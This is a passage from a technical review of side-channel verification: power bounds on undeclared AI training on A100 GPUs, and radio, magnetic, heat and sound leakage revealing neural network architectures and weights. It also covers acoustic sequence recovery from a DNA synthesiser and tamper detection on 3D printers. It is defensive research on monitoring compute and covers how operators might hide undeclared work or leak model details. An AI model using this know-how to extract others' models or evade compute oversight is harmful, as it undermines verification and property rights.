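For declared work in a 16-bit format, r₁ and r₂ are the 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules from the megajoule example. Kimpson and colleagues measured the overhead in 25 short recordings of an idle card, in states from completely cold to just after heavy work. The overhead ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts. They allowed a further 5% at each end for measurement error, which gives a ΔP₀ of 41.2 watts.

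To find q, they ran a fixed job in a ten-second window, added different amounts of other work and measured how much the total energy rose. The rise was almost exactly proportional to the added work, and each additional 8-bit operation used at least 0.51 picojoules. This is less than the 0.786 in the earlier measurement because that figure included a share of the chip's baseline energy use, which added operations don't increase.

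An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or twice as many 8-bit ones, so γ is 2. The worst case is at h = 0.42, where the energy limit is

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 41.2/(0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.90 + 0.26 = 1.16

and the time limit is 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. (Picojoules and trillions cancel in the second term.) At full speed the card could do about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations in a day. A β of 1.16 means that the power reading cannot exclude another 3.1 × 10¹⁹ on top of the declared work. β can exceed 1 because the undeclared operations may be in a faster format.

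The reading is more informative when the operator declares either very little work or a great deal. For a machine declared idle, the formula gives a β of 0.26, all of it from uncertainty about the overhead. For a machine declared fully busy, it gives zero because no time is left for other work. The zero doesn't depend on the power reading, but it does require proof that the declared work took place.

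The figure of 1.16 assumes the least favourable value of every quantity, and there may be no real job that reaches all of them at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also looked for a lower limit on how much undeclared computing could pass unnoticed. They ran pairs of jobs on another A100, each pair with the same declared work and about the same total energy. In the most extreme pair, one job included extra operations worth 0.41 of the machine's capacity, and its energy still passed the verifier's test. The formula gives 0.72 for that amount of declared work, so the true limit in that case lies between 0.41 and 0.72.

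In some ways 1.16 is too high. It uses Nvidia's published peak speeds, and with the speeds the researchers actually reached it would be 0.91. The 0.51 picojoules also come from multiplying matrices of zeros, which does no useful computing.

The bound is probably too low in other ways. The computing centre did not let Kimpson and colleagues set the clock speed, which stayed within about 3% during the main measurements, so the bound leaves out most of the possible variation in voltage. They also read energy from the chip's own counter, which is acceptable in a laboratory but not in an inspection. A separate meter on the power supply would pick up conversion losses and perhaps cooling, which add to the uncertainty about overhead.

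### What more information would achieve

The figure of 1.16 applies to a verifier who has already checked the number format of the declared work. The next table shows how β falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row includes the knowledge and assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
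| Undeclared work costs at least as much as a typical language-model layer | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work replaces the range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules with a measured value, much as fitting the formula to known programs did in the cooperative experiments. But the re-run requires the program and its actual data, because the values of the numbers affect the energy used. This loses much of the advantage of a power meter, which is that nobody has to read the operator's code. The trusted computers that Baker and colleagues propose for re-runs could keep the program and data hidden from the verifier.

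The verifier also needs similar hardware. Three other A100s agreed with the first to within 2–3%, and the β of 0.34 allows for a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation between chips. Kimpson and colleagues suggest a difference of 0.2 for chips from different makers, which would raise β to about 0.54.

The clock speed is a bigger obstacle. The operator's chip may have run at a different speed and voltage from the verifier's, which would change its energy per operation. Unless the verifier can observe the operator's clock, β stays at about 1 and re-running the work gains almost nothing. The chip could report its clock speed in a signed message, or the site could lock the speed, but Kimpson and colleagues judge that nobody can do either reliably today.

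Lowering the figure from 0.34 to 0.071 requires no further access, but it assumes that anyone doing undeclared work wants useful results. Kimpson and colleagues ran a layer of Pythia, an open language model, on real text in a mostly 8-bit form. The layer used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times the energy needed to multiply zeros, so the same unexplained energy would allow only a fifth as many operations. The assumption is sensible, but they measured only two versions of one layer, and a verifier could not confirm that undeclared work used at least that much energy per operation.

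The last step rules out the lowest idle readings, which came from a cold card, and narrows the overhead range to 31.3 watts. A trusted measurement of the overhead would lower β to 0.030.

A verifier might instead assume that undeclared training uses a 16-bit format, reasoning that 8-bit integers are impractical for training a leading model. β is then 0.66, or 0.23 if the verifier also re-runs the declared work. The assumption is reasonable for the A100 but may not hold for newer chips. Tao and colleagues train large models on B300s partly in an 8-bit floating-point format because it is faster.

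The earlier cluster of 1,000 H100s has a combined peak of 10¹⁸ operations per second. If the A100's values of β applied to it, undeclared training could reach 10²⁴ operations without showing in the power readings in about 28 days at a β of 0.41, or 196 days at 0.059. The true figures could be quite different, because nobody has measured β for an H100 or for a group of machines. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their formula to a whole site, where the operator also chooses how to divide the declared work among thousands of chips.

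All of these figures use only the total energy. If r and P₀ could change freely from moment to moment, the shape of the power trace would add no information about the number of operations. But a real chip's power can rise and fall only so fast, and its clock speed follows set rules, so a verifier who modelled these limits could probably narrow the range. Adding an antenna beside the rack might help more. Circuits give off radio waves at the frequency at which they switch, so the antenna might pick up the clock speed, which the verifier could use to look up the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tried this.

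## Magnetic fields, radio, heat and sound from computers

A power meter has to be attached to the operator's cable or circuit board, but magnetic fields, radio waves, heat and sound spread beyond the machine, so an observer can sometimes measure them without touching it. Security researchers have used radio to work out the layers of a neural network from several metres away, but they have learned little more from heat and fan noise than how hard the machines were working. Most of these researchers were studying what a thief or saboteur could learn, so their experiments show what leaks from a machine whose owner isn't trying to hide anything.

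### Magnetic fields

*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, 2021) used a three-dollar sensor to record the magnetic field of a GPU's power cable while the GPU ran an unknown neural network. A recording of a single run revealed the network's architecture in detail, including the sequence of layers and their hyperparameters (settings such as a layer's size). This works because a network runs its layers one after another, and different layers load the chip differently. The method requires knowing the input's dimensions, but not its contents.

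The field fades quickly with distance. The return wire cancels most of it, and at a distance r much larger than the gap d between the two wires, what remains is only about

B = μ₀Id/2πr².

A cable carrying 50 amperes out and back through two conductors one centimetre apart produces a magnetic field of 40 microtesla at five centimetres from the cable, but only 1.6 microtesla at 25 centimetres. The fluctuations in the field that carry the information are smaller still.

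*MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a similarly cheap sensor to detect hackers secretly mining cryptocurrency on GPUs. Mining repeats a short sequence of computing and reading from memory, which the GPU schedules in batches at a steady rate. The magnetic field therefore has a peak at one frequency, between about 500 and 2,600 hertz depending on the card. The peak disappeared when the researchers removed either the computing or the memory reading from the mining program, and training a neural network did not produce it.

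With the sensor on the outside of the computer's case, the system detected an average of 98.6% of one-second recordings of mining across 14 GPU models. It was also tested on up to 80 ordinary tasks per card, where its false-alarm rate averaged 0.31%, with a maximum of 0.69%. At the average rate, a monitor that judged every second separately would raise about 270 false alarms a day.

Detection stayed above 98% at 28 centimetres through a plastic panel and above 91% at 24 centimetres through a metal one. The metal made little difference because thin sheets block slowly changing magnetic fields poorly. The sensor also worked in a server room with more than 30 other machines, where it detected 97.4% of mining without a false alarm. It did less well on unfamiliar hardware. When trained on one card, it detected 83.3% of mining on the other 13 on average, and 49% on the worst.

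Xiao, Li and colleagues also tested three evasion attempts aimed specifically at their detector. Two left detection above 99%, and the third reduced it to 70.6%. Detection fell below 50% when demanding games or graphics programs took most of the GPU's time. Cao, Xu and colleagues use unsupervised learning, which does not need labelled examples, for the same task in *Unveiling the Superiority of Unsupervised Learning on GPU Cryptojacking Detection*.

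A remote hacker can change only the software, but an AI operator could also move the sensor or rebuild the machine around it. The closest equivalent for AI training is Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe, which also senses a magnetic field but must be placed around the cable.

### Radio through a wall

Radio waves weaken more slowly with distance than the magnetic field around a two-wire cable. Well away from the source, doubling the distance halves the strength of a radio wave's field but cuts the cable's to a quarter. Components such as a GPU's memory clock constantly give off radio signals, whose strength changes as the chip reads and writes its memory, much as an AM radio station transmits music by varying the strength of a steady wave. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) used these signals to recover neural network architectures without going near the cable.

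The researchers tested their software using five consumer Nvidia GPUs and 260 networks it had not seen before. From one metre away, the software identified the type of layer correctly for 97.6% of the running time and got 94.0% of the hyperparameters right. The average recording took about a tenth of a second.

The 97.6% figure slightly overstates the accuracy of the reconstruction, because it is a share of time and so gives long layers more weight than short ones. The researchers also counted the corrections needed to turn the reconstructed list of layers into the true one. The average was 0.14 corrections per layer, or about one for every seven layers, and for ResNet-101, a deep image-recognition network, it was one for every five. These errors had little effect on image recognition. When the researchers built four of the reconstructed networks and trained them on the same data as the originals,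 the accuracy of each was within one percentage point of the original's.

They then varied the conditions for one of the GPUs. The table gives the share of running time during which the software identified the layer correctly and the share of hyperparameters it got right.

| Condition | Layers | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
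| Wi-Fi access point 1 m from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Antenna 5 m away | at least 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Antenna 7 m away | 42.3% | not given |

Xiao, Feng and colleagues put the working range at six metres. The best results also depended on having examples from the right kind of machine. When the software was trained on a GPU of a different generation, it identified layers correctly only 70.5% of the time on average. When it was trained on networks written with one of the two most common programming libraries and tested on networks written with the other, the figure was 67% or 83%, depending on which library was used for training. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier had almost no trouble with new GPU models, but it only had to tell training from other work, a much easier task.

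All the networks ran inference on a single consumer GPU. The researchers show that large language models also produce recognisable patterns, but give no accuracy for models that run on several GPUs at once. They did not record training. The optimizer update in training is mostly memory traffic, so it might well be visible in a signal that follows memory use, but this has not been tested.

### From architecture to weights

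The architecture is only a model's blueprint. The developer spent the training money on the weights, which are most of the model's parameters. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) investigated whether weights leak too.

The researchers first placed a probe directly over the exposed chip of a small Jetson Orin Nano computer. The computer ran a tiny network with two main layers, and they recovered all 288 weights of the first layer. Recovering a weight typically took 100,000 to 300,000 recordings, though one weight took only about 10,000 when they combined several signals from each recording. Earlier work had needed millions. But the researchers had to choose the network's inputs themselves, which an outsider usually can't do.

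The results were much weaker at a distance. Horvath and colleagues used an antenna to record an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card, from a metre away through glass while it ran a version of Meta's Llama with about a billion weights. They assumed they already knew seven weights in a group of eight, and ranked 5,106 possible values for the eighth by how well each fitted two million recordings. In the three examples they give, the true value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. Some information about individual weights therefore escapes, but the researchers say that exploiting it at this range is not yet practical.

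The number of tokens the model generated was much easier to see, because each token takes one pass through the model and each pass appeared as a separate block in the recording. Larger batches made the passes longer, though not in proportion. A verifier who wants to apply Rahman and Tajdari's factor of three between the energy of training and inference needs to know how much text the chip processed. The number of passes is only part of that information, because a pass may serve one user or a hundred.

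An observation by Horvath and colleagues casts some doubt on Kimpson, Baker and Graham's suggestion of using an antenna to measure a chip's clock speed. When a larger batch raised the card's reported clock speed by 12%, Horvath and colleagues found almost no signal at the new frequency, while the signal at the old one continued. They think the clock may have been jumping between the two frequencies. A verifier who relied on the radio signal would have underestimated the clock speed, and if voltage had risen in proportion, the true energy per operation would have been about 25% higher than the verifier assumed. The experiment used a single card and had another purpose, so it doesn't rule the idea out.

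### Why heat is slow

A simple model shows how temperature lags behind power. If a machine draws power P, the temperature T of the machine or the air around it changes according to

C dT/dt = P − (T − T₀)/R,

where T₀ is the temperature of the surroundings, C is the heat needed to warm the material by one degree, and R describes how well the material holds on to its heat. After a sudden change in power, the temperature covers about 63% of the way to its new level in a time τ = RC. Power swings that repeat f times a second appear in the temperature at only

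1/√(1 + (2πfτ)²)

of the size they would have if it responded at once.

Suppose τ is one minute and a fully loaded machine warms the air at a sensor by 10°C. A training run whose power rises and falls by 17% of its peak once a second would change the temperature by 1.7°C either way if the air responded immediately. With the delay, the change is 377 times smaller, or less than 0.005°C, which a slight draught would hide. An hour-long increase in load would show up almost in full. A thermometer can therefore show how heavily a site's computers are loaded, but it is practically useless for detecting the rhythm of training or the brief optimizer update.

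A one-minute delay is realistic for heat carried by air in a data centre. *Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Islam, Ren and Wierman, 2017) studied buildings where several companies keep their own servers. It found that hot air from other tenants' servers drifts back through the room and carries information about how much power they are using. The owners of such buildings often sell more power capacity than they have, because tenants rarely all need their full share at once. A hostile tenant who knew when the others were busy could add its own load then and overload the supply.

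Islam, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Some Like It Loud*, point out several weaknesses of monitoring servers by their heat. Heat from distant servers can take more than a minute to arrive, and an observer needs a model of how air moves through the room. Many modern data centres also enclose their hot air to cool more efficiently, which weakens or removes the signal.

### Temperature inside the chip and from orbit

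With a sensor inside the chip, the signal doesn't have to travel far through the air. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) recorded on-chip temperature and power readings from an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU, seven times a second for two minutes while it ran one of eight public language models. They trained a neural network to recognise from these readings which of four families the model belonged to. The network was right 89% of the time on average. Half of the models came from one family, so always naming that family would have been right 50% of the time.

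The classifier distinguished the versions within two of the families without error, but it had only two or four known versions to choose from. Other work running on the same GPU hardly affected the classifier's performance. The training and test recordings came from the same eight models, so the experiment shows that software can recognise known models but doesn't show that it can reconstruct unknown ones.

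The result is also weak evidence about heat alone, because Chaudhuri and colleagues used temperature and power together and do not report results for temperature by itself. Temperature rose faster for larger models, which suggests that it mainly reflected load. A dishonest operator could also falsify these readings. Nvidia responded to the study by saying that telemetry should be off in security-sensitive settings, which would leave a verifier with no readings.

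Satellites can observe heat from much further away, but infrequently and in less detail. The thermal cameras on the American satellites Landsat 8 and 9 cannot resolve details much smaller than 100 metres, and each satellite passes over the same place every 16 days. A site that releases 100 megawatts over ten hectares gives off 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as the midday sun delivers, so an image could well show that it is running. Estimating its load would be harder, because the cameras measure surface temperature, while the cooling equipment carries most of the heat away in air or water vapour. A series of images might still show that a site had started up or grown, but it could not show what the computers were doing, because the two satellites together provide at best one image every eight days.

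### Fans and other sounds

Servers' fans speed up as they get hotter, so fan noise is an indirect measure of power. Islam, Yang and colleagues tested how well a tenant in a shared data centre could use microphones on its own racks to judge when the other tenants were busy. The room's air conditioning was often louder than the servers, but its noise had a different mix of frequencies, so they could filter most of it out. Their system caught 54% of the periods when the other tenants' load was high enough for an overload, and 48% of its alerts were correct.

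Fan noise also has much of the same delay as heat, because the fans respond only once the machine has warmed up. The noise depends on how the manufacturer has programmed the fans. The most powerful AI servers now rely mainly on liquid cooling, so there is less fan noise to measure.

Electronic components make fainter sounds that vary directly with the computation. *SoK*, a survey of acoustic side channels by Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2023), describes how Daniel Genkin and colleagues recovered complete 4,096-bit encryption keys from the sound of a computer decrypting messages. They used a mobile phone or a sensitive microphone close to the machine. Their task was much easier than identifying unknown work in a hall full of servers, because the program repeated a known calculation with a single unknown key.

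In the 1950s, British intelligence recovered the key of a cipher machine in an Egyptian embassy by listening to it. Most of the later studies that Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues list concern keyboards, touchscreens, printers and similar devices, many of which have moving parts. In their table, only the fan-noise experiment concerns a data centre, and none of the studies concerns AI accelerators.

### A faster signal in the wiring

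Islam and Ren (2018), in *Ohm's Law in Data Centers*, found a quicker way for one tenant to track the others' power use. The power supply in a modern server contains a circuit that switches on and off 40,000 to 100,000 times a second. The switching leaves a small ripple in the voltage of the shared power lines, and the ripple grows as the server draws more power. In a prototype of a small data centre, the ripple measured inside one tenant's server tracked the other tenants' power use with a correlation of more than 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match) and a delay of about a second.

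Using this signal, their system caught 64% of the periods when an overload was possible, and half of its alerts were correct, which is only slightly better than the result for fan noise. Islam and Ren report a wider gap when the attacker may add load 10% of the time. Measuring voltage then caught more than 80% of the opportunities, while measuring heat or sound caught about half or fewer. The experiments had different settings, so the comparison is rough.

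A verifier can use the ripple to measure power draw from elsewhere on the circuit, but it provides no more information about the computation than an ordinary power meter would.

### Distance, speed and detail

The next table compares the signals that an observer can measure outside the computer. The distances and times are those at which the studies got useful results, or those they describe as typical.

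| Signal | Distance | Time needed | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field at the cable | Next to the cable | One run of the network | The network's layers and hyperparameters |
| Magnetic field outside the case | About 25 cm | About 1 second | Whether a GPU was mining cryptocurrency |
| Radio | Up to 6 m | About 0.1 seconds | The network's layers and hyperparameters |
| Voltage ripple | Anywhere on the shared power lines | About 1 second | How much power other tenants used |
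| Warm air | 5–10 m | A minute or more | When other tenants' load was high |
| Fan noise | 5–10 m | Up to a minute or more | When other tenants' load was high |

Radio offers the best combination of distance and detail, but in a data centre an antenna would pick up many chips at once. A circle with a radius of five metres covers about 79 square metres, enough for about 30 racks if each takes up 2.5 square metres, including its share of the aisles. With 72 accelerators per rack, as in Nvidia's large systems, an antenna in the middle would receive signals from over 2,000 chips. Xiao, Feng and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the GPUs in a multi-GPU system, but have not tried it. The common rhythm of a large training run might still be detectable in the combined signal, as it is in the site's power draw, but the antenna would then reveal little more than a power meter does.

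Metal shielding would also stop the radio signal from reaching a distant antenna, according to Horvath and colleagues. An operator would have a legitimate reason to install it, since a competitor with an antenna could otherwise learn the architecture of the operator's models. The verifier would then have to put the antenna inside the shielding and could no longer measure from a distance.

None of these studies uses radio, heat or sound to verify AI training against an uncooperative operator. Of the signals in the table, only the magnetic field has been tested this way, in the current-probe experiments on single accelerators. Sound is more promising for machines that do their work with valves, pumps and motors.

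## What the sound of a DNA synthesiser reveals

A DNA synthesiser makes strands of DNA to order by opening valves and pushing chemicals through pipes, which makes noise. In *Oligo-Snoop*, Faezi, Chhetri and colleagues (2019) recorded one of these machines and used the sound to work out which of the four DNA bases it was adding at each step. They identified the correct base about 88% of the time. In their tests, this was accurate enough to recognise a known gene, but it is far too low to read a long strand exactly. Nobody seems to have tried the method on a second machine.

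### How the machine works

DNA stores information as a sequence of four bases (A, C, G and T). A synthesiser makes short single strands, which laboratories use as they are or join into longer pieces. It grows many copies of a strand on a solid support, adding one base to each per cycle. In each cycle it removes a protective chemical group from the ends of the strands, delivers the next base with a catalyst that attaches it, blocks any strands that failed to react from growing further, and stabilises the new bond.

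The researchers used an Applied Biosystems 3400, on which a cycle lasts nearly eight minutes and involves 48 valve operations. Only the delivery of the base, which lasts about five seconds, differs from one cycle to the next. All the information about the sequence is therefore in about 1% of the recording.

The differences in sound have two sources. The valves are nearly identical, but they sit in different parts of the housing, so their clicks echo differently. The flowing liquid also makes the pipes vibrate, and the vibration depends on the pipe's shape and the liquid's density. People can hear the clicks but can't tell the bases apart from the sound.

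### How much of the sequence the sound contains

The researchers put a portable recorder on the machine or on the bench within 10 centimetres of it. They also used a contact microphone, which picks up vibrations from the machine's surface and almost no noise from the room. After training on seven strands of 60 bases each, their software identified 88.07% of base deliveries correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

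That figure comes from deliveries picked at random, so the software had probably learned from other parts of the same runs. A stricter test used four new strands. A team member who was not doing the listening chose them, and the listener saw the true sequences only after submitting the results. The last column of the table shows the probability of an error-free reading at 88.07% accuracy per base.

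| What the strand coded for | Bases | Identified correctly | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a conotoxin, a lethal poison | 15 | 13 | 15% |
| One chain of human insulin | 63 | 57 | 0.03% |
| A short protein fragment | 45 | 39 | 0.3% |
| Another short protein fragment | 45 | 40 | 0.3% |

In total, the software identified 149 of the 168 bases, or 88.7%, so the original figure also holds for new strands. But it got none of the four strands completely right at the first attempt.

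### How errors add up

If a listener identifies each base correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all n bases right is pⁿ. At 90% accuracy and 20 bases, this is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

so the listener reads the whole strand without error only 12% of the time. The average reading contains two errors. To get a 200-base strand entirely right half of the time, the listener would need to be 99.65% accurate on each base.

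A reading with errors still narrows the possibilities. There are about 1.1 trillion possible strands of 20 bases, but only 32,551 of them differ from a given reading in three places or fewer. At 90% accuracy per base, the true strand is among these 87% of the time.

Faezi and colleagues shorten the list further by ranking the possible strands by probability. For each base, the software gives a probability for all four letters, and the probability of a strand is the product of the probabilities of its letters. In one of their examples, the most probable three-letter strand scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288. The second guess has a different last letter, with a probability of 0.35, and scores 0.252. The errors in the four test strands also followed a pattern, since 12 of the 19 confused G with T. Using a ranked list, the researchers reached the correct 15-base strand after about 21 guesses, out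 of roughly a billion possibilities.

Ranked guessing works much less well for long strands. If the first reading has k errors, every strand that corrects some or none of them ranks above the one that corrects them all, so the true strand ranks 2ᵏ-th at best. That is fourth with two errors and 64th with six. A 200-base strand read at 88% accuracy has about 24 errors, so the true strand ranks about 17 millionth at best. The listener also has to know when a guess is right, which may take a laboratory experiment. Faezi and colleagues accept that perfectly reconstructing long strands from sound alone may be impossible.

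Their other correction method is to look up the imperfect reading in BLAST, a public tool that finds the most similar known sequences. For all four test strands, the reading led to much the same matches as the true sequence. The genetic code helps because several different three-base sequences can stand for the same building block of a protein, so some errors don't change the protein.

The universities' press releases made these results sound stronger than they were. *Machines whisper our secrets* (Ober, 2019) reported that extra software raised the accuracy to almost 100%. But BLAST finds relatives of a sequence that are already in its database, rather than reading the sequence itself. It would help to identify a known toxin gene, but would be of little use for a new design with no close relatives in the database.

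### Distance and background noise

In simulated tests, accuracy stayed above 80% up to a distance of 70 centimetres and then fell noticeably. Instead of moving the microphone, the researchers weakened the recordings from the contact microphone and added a constant level of room noise. They used the rule that sound drops by 20 log₁₀(r₂/r₁) decibels as the distance grows from r₁ to r₂, which gives a drop of 17 decibels between 10 and 70 centimetres. The machine's sound level was 77 decibels close up, so about 60 would remain, roughly the level of normal conversation. The rule describes sound spreading in the open, whereas a real room adds echoes that could blur the differences between valves.

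The researchers also tested background noise by adding it to recordings. Conversation and noise like that of an air conditioner had little effect on accuracy at ordinary levels. Any noise lowered accuracy if it was loud enough, and high-pitched noise did so at lower volumes.

Recording distance matters a great deal to a thief with a hidden phone, but much less to an authorised overseer, who could attach a microphone to the synthesiser.

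### One machine in one laboratory

The researchers trained and tested the software on the same machine, so the experiment does not show whether it would work on another 3400, let alone another model. They chose the 3400 partly on the advice of a sales expert, who called it and the ABI 394 the workhorses of the industry. But the expert also said that 95% of customers used the 394, which the researchers did not test. They also made only one strand at a time, although the 3400 can make four in parallel. Two years later, Faezi (2021), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems*, still left tests on other machines to future work.

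Results from computers suggest that a method trained on one synthesiser could work less well on another. Xiao, Li and colleagues used a magnetic sensor to detect cryptocurrency mining, and it did considerably worse on graphics cards that were not in the training data. Two synthesisers of the same model should have their valves in the same places, but a slightly different bend in a pipe might change its sound.

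An overseer with access could avoid the problem by training the software separately on each machine. Training it on the 3400 took 56 hours of recording and $300 of chemicals. A person also had to check that the software had found the right five seconds in every cycle, which took about 20 minutes for a 60-base strand. This is practical for a few machines but would be tedious for hundreds.

The researchers mainly present their work as a warning about the theft of trade secrets, but they also suggest using the technique against bioterrorism. In Bell (2019), *Scientists eavesdrop on DNA synthesizer to steal genetic blueprint*, Mohammad Al Faruque, who led the laboratory, proposed that government agencies could use it for monitoring. A 2021 project poster, *Low-Cost, High-Throughput Cyber-Physical Synthesis of Encrypted DNA*, repeated the idea without new accuracy figures. Covert monitoring of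 a suspect would be harder than an agreed inspection, because the police could not spend 56 hours making test strands on the suspect's machine. They would have to train the software on a similar machine, an approach nobody has tested.

### Machines that make many strands at once

The 3400 gives each base its own valve and makes strands one delivery at a time. *A Bird-Eye view on DNA Storage Simulators* (2024) describes chip-based synthesisers that instead use thousands of tiny electrodes to control where the chemical reactions take place. It also describes pools of more than a thousand different strands.

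In such a machine, the liquid can flow over the whole chip while the electrodes determine which strands take up the base. A pool of 1,000 strands with 100 bases each contains 100,000 bases. If the machine offers all four bases in turn for each position, it makes only 400 deliveries, and it could make them in the same order whatever the strands' sequences were. The sound of the valves might then show that the machine was running and how long the strands were, but not their sequences, which would be in the electrical signals to the chip.

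Enzymatic synthesisers attach bases with enzymes instead of the older chemistry. Laboratories can already buy one, the SYNTAX machine described in SelectScience's *DNA Script expands on-demand DNA synthesis in India*. It still has to move liquids, so it may well make revealing sounds, but there seem to be no published recordings to test this.

### Defences and later work

Faezi and colleagues recommend several ways for manufacturers and laboratories to protect their sequences:

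- using identical valves and pipes in a symmetrical layout, with padding to absorb vibration;
- adding background noise;
- adding harmless extra steps at random around each delivery, which may slow the machine down;
- keeping visitors and unauthorised recording devices out of the room.

They measured how well the noise would work, but not the others. A related project by Brisk, Grover and colleagues, *Secure Cyber Physical DNA Manufacturing for Life Science Applications*, aimed to design a new synthesis process with built-in defences against side channels. Manufacturers do not appear to have responded publicly to the 2019 study. If they made their machines quieter to protect customers' secrets, an overseer would lose the signal too.

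The attack has had little follow-up. The 2023 survey of acoustic side channels by Wang and colleagues describes no other attack on a DNA synthesiser, and the research group's later publications repeat the original results.

### Listening or reading the order

The usual safeguard against dangerous DNA is to screen orders before making them. The company compares the ordered sequence with a database of known hazards and checks who the customer is. Screening can be precise because it works from the exact sequence. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports that two of four screening programs reliably detected fragments of hazardous sequences as short as 50 bases, even when AI had rewritten them. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes SecureDNA, a free system that screens every order of 30 bases or more while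 keeping the customer's sequence private. Its developers have run it on 67 million bases of DNA from providers in the United States, Europe and China.

Sound can't match this. At 88% accuracy per base, a stretch of 30 bases would be recovered without error only about 2% of the time, and a stretch of 50 about 0.2% of the time. Software would have to accept approximate matches, which would probably mean more false alarms. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that many screening systems look for similarity to known hazards, and that AI can help to design sequences that do the same thing as those hazards without looking similar. A sequence recovered from sound would have to go through the same comparison, so listening would share this weakness, and errors in the recovered sequence would make the comparison less reliable.

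Screening depends on laboratories keeping an honest record of what they make. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) describes SecureDNA as a tool for "honest" synthesis laboratories. A laboratory that owns a synthesiser could screen one sequence and make another, or not screen at all. Coverage is also incomplete. A new US policy applies only to federally funded science, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Screening by more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines is still a goal for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026).

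Sound could be more useful for checking the record than for replacing it. Suppose a laboratory declares a 60-base strand, and an overseer compares the declared sequence with the recording. If the declaration is true, about 53 bases should match. If the machine is making something unrelated, about 15 should match by chance. Random variation is around three bases either way, so the overseer could easily tell the two cases apart, despite almost never being able to read the whole strand without error. A signature check has the same advantage over a classifier on an AI accelerator. The comparison would miss a few changed bases, because they would look like the seven or so ordinary misreadings. It would also cover only machines that the overseer knew about, and nobody has yet tried it on a real synthesiser.

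## Power and sound as checks on printers, pharmacy machines and robots

Researchers have used power, sound and radio signals to check other machines that do physical work, including 3D printers, a pharmacy machine that mixes intravenous feeds, and a small robot arm. These experiments are the nearest published evidence on checking automated laboratory equipment. The monitors caught most of the changes the researchers made, but some did no better than chance in a noisy room or with a less sensitive receiver. The researchers mostly assumed that the machine's owner wanted the monitor to work and that the threat came from hackers, disloyal employees or malicious software.

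### Comparing a run with a known good one

The method is simplest in the case of a 3D printer. The user prints an object while recording the printer's sound or electric current, and then tests the object to make sure it came out right. When the printer makes the same object again, software lines up the new recording with the old one and looks for differences. If x₀(t) is the reference and x(t) the new recording, a basic monitor raises an alarm when

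|x(t) − x₀(t)| > θ

for more than a few readings. The threshold θ is slightly above the largest difference between good runs.

This is much like the signature check that Kimpson ran on a GPU, but it is easier to confirm that the reference is genuine because a printer, unlike a GPU, leaves a physical product to examine. Moore, Gatlin and colleagues (2017), in *Power Consumption-based Detection of Sabotage Attacks in Additive Manufacturing*, suggest testing a printed part to destruction to confirm that nobody tampered with the reference run.

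### Motor currents in a 3D printer

A desktop 3D printer melts plastic and lays it down in layers. Two motors control horizontal movement, a third controls vertical movement, and a fourth feeds the plastic. The printer's built-in software turns a list of commands into currents for the motors. A hacker who controls the software can show the user a false picture of the print, but the motors still need the right current for the movements they actually make.

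Moore and colleagues clamped a current probe around a wire to each motor in turn and printed a small ten-layer cube at least ten times per motor. They then changed individual commands and recorded at least three prints of each altered version. The currents of the two horizontal motors revealed every added, deleted or reordered move, with no false alarms on the normal prints. An extra move raised the difference between the measured current and the reference from under 0.5 amperes to nearly 2 amperes.

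The other two motors never triggered an alarm, although a person could see the changes in their recordings. As a result, the monitor missed one type of sabotage, in which the printer made a planned move without feeding plastic, leaving a gap. The horizontal motors moved as planned, so only the feed motor's current could reveal the gap, and that current varied too much between normal prints for the monitor to detect the change.

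The group later improved the method. In *Detecting sabotage attacks in additive manufacturing using actuator power signatures*, Gatlin, Belikovetsky and colleagues (2019) tested five kinds of change and reliably detected all but one, even when the change affected only a single command. According to Ben-Gurion University's *Actuator Power Signatures Defend Against Additive Manufacturing Sabotage Attacks*, the new version also detected gaps. It was weak during the brief transition between layers, which gave the software only two or three windows to analyze, too few to tell tampering from chance variation. It also did not account for small deviations that build up gradually, and the researchers had not yet tested it on other printers.

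*Power-Based Intrusion Detection for Additive Manufacturing* proposes a single sensor outside the printer, which is easier to install than a sensor on every motor. The sensor measures only total power, so a neural network has to separate the motors' contributions.

### Listening to a print

A microphone is even easier to install. Moore and colleagues report that in 2016, members of the group that later recorded the DNA synthesiser used sound to detect tampering with 3D prints and caught about 77% of the changes. In *See No Evil, Hear No Evil, Feel No Evil, Print No Evil?*, Bayens, Le and colleagues (2017) adapted the kind of software that phone apps use to identify songs. They recorded one good print, cut the recording into slices of 90 or 120 seconds, and stored each slice as if it were a separate song. A later print passed if the software recognised all the slices, in the right order and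 with enough confidence.

They tested the system on the pattern of plastic inside an object, which determines its strength but can't be seen from outside. The altered prints had the right outer shape but the wrong internal pattern or density. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct print matched the reference better than a randomly chosen altered one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

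| Test | Probability |
|---|---|
| Rectangular block, worst result | 0.78 |
| Top-hat shape, same printer | at least 0.985 |
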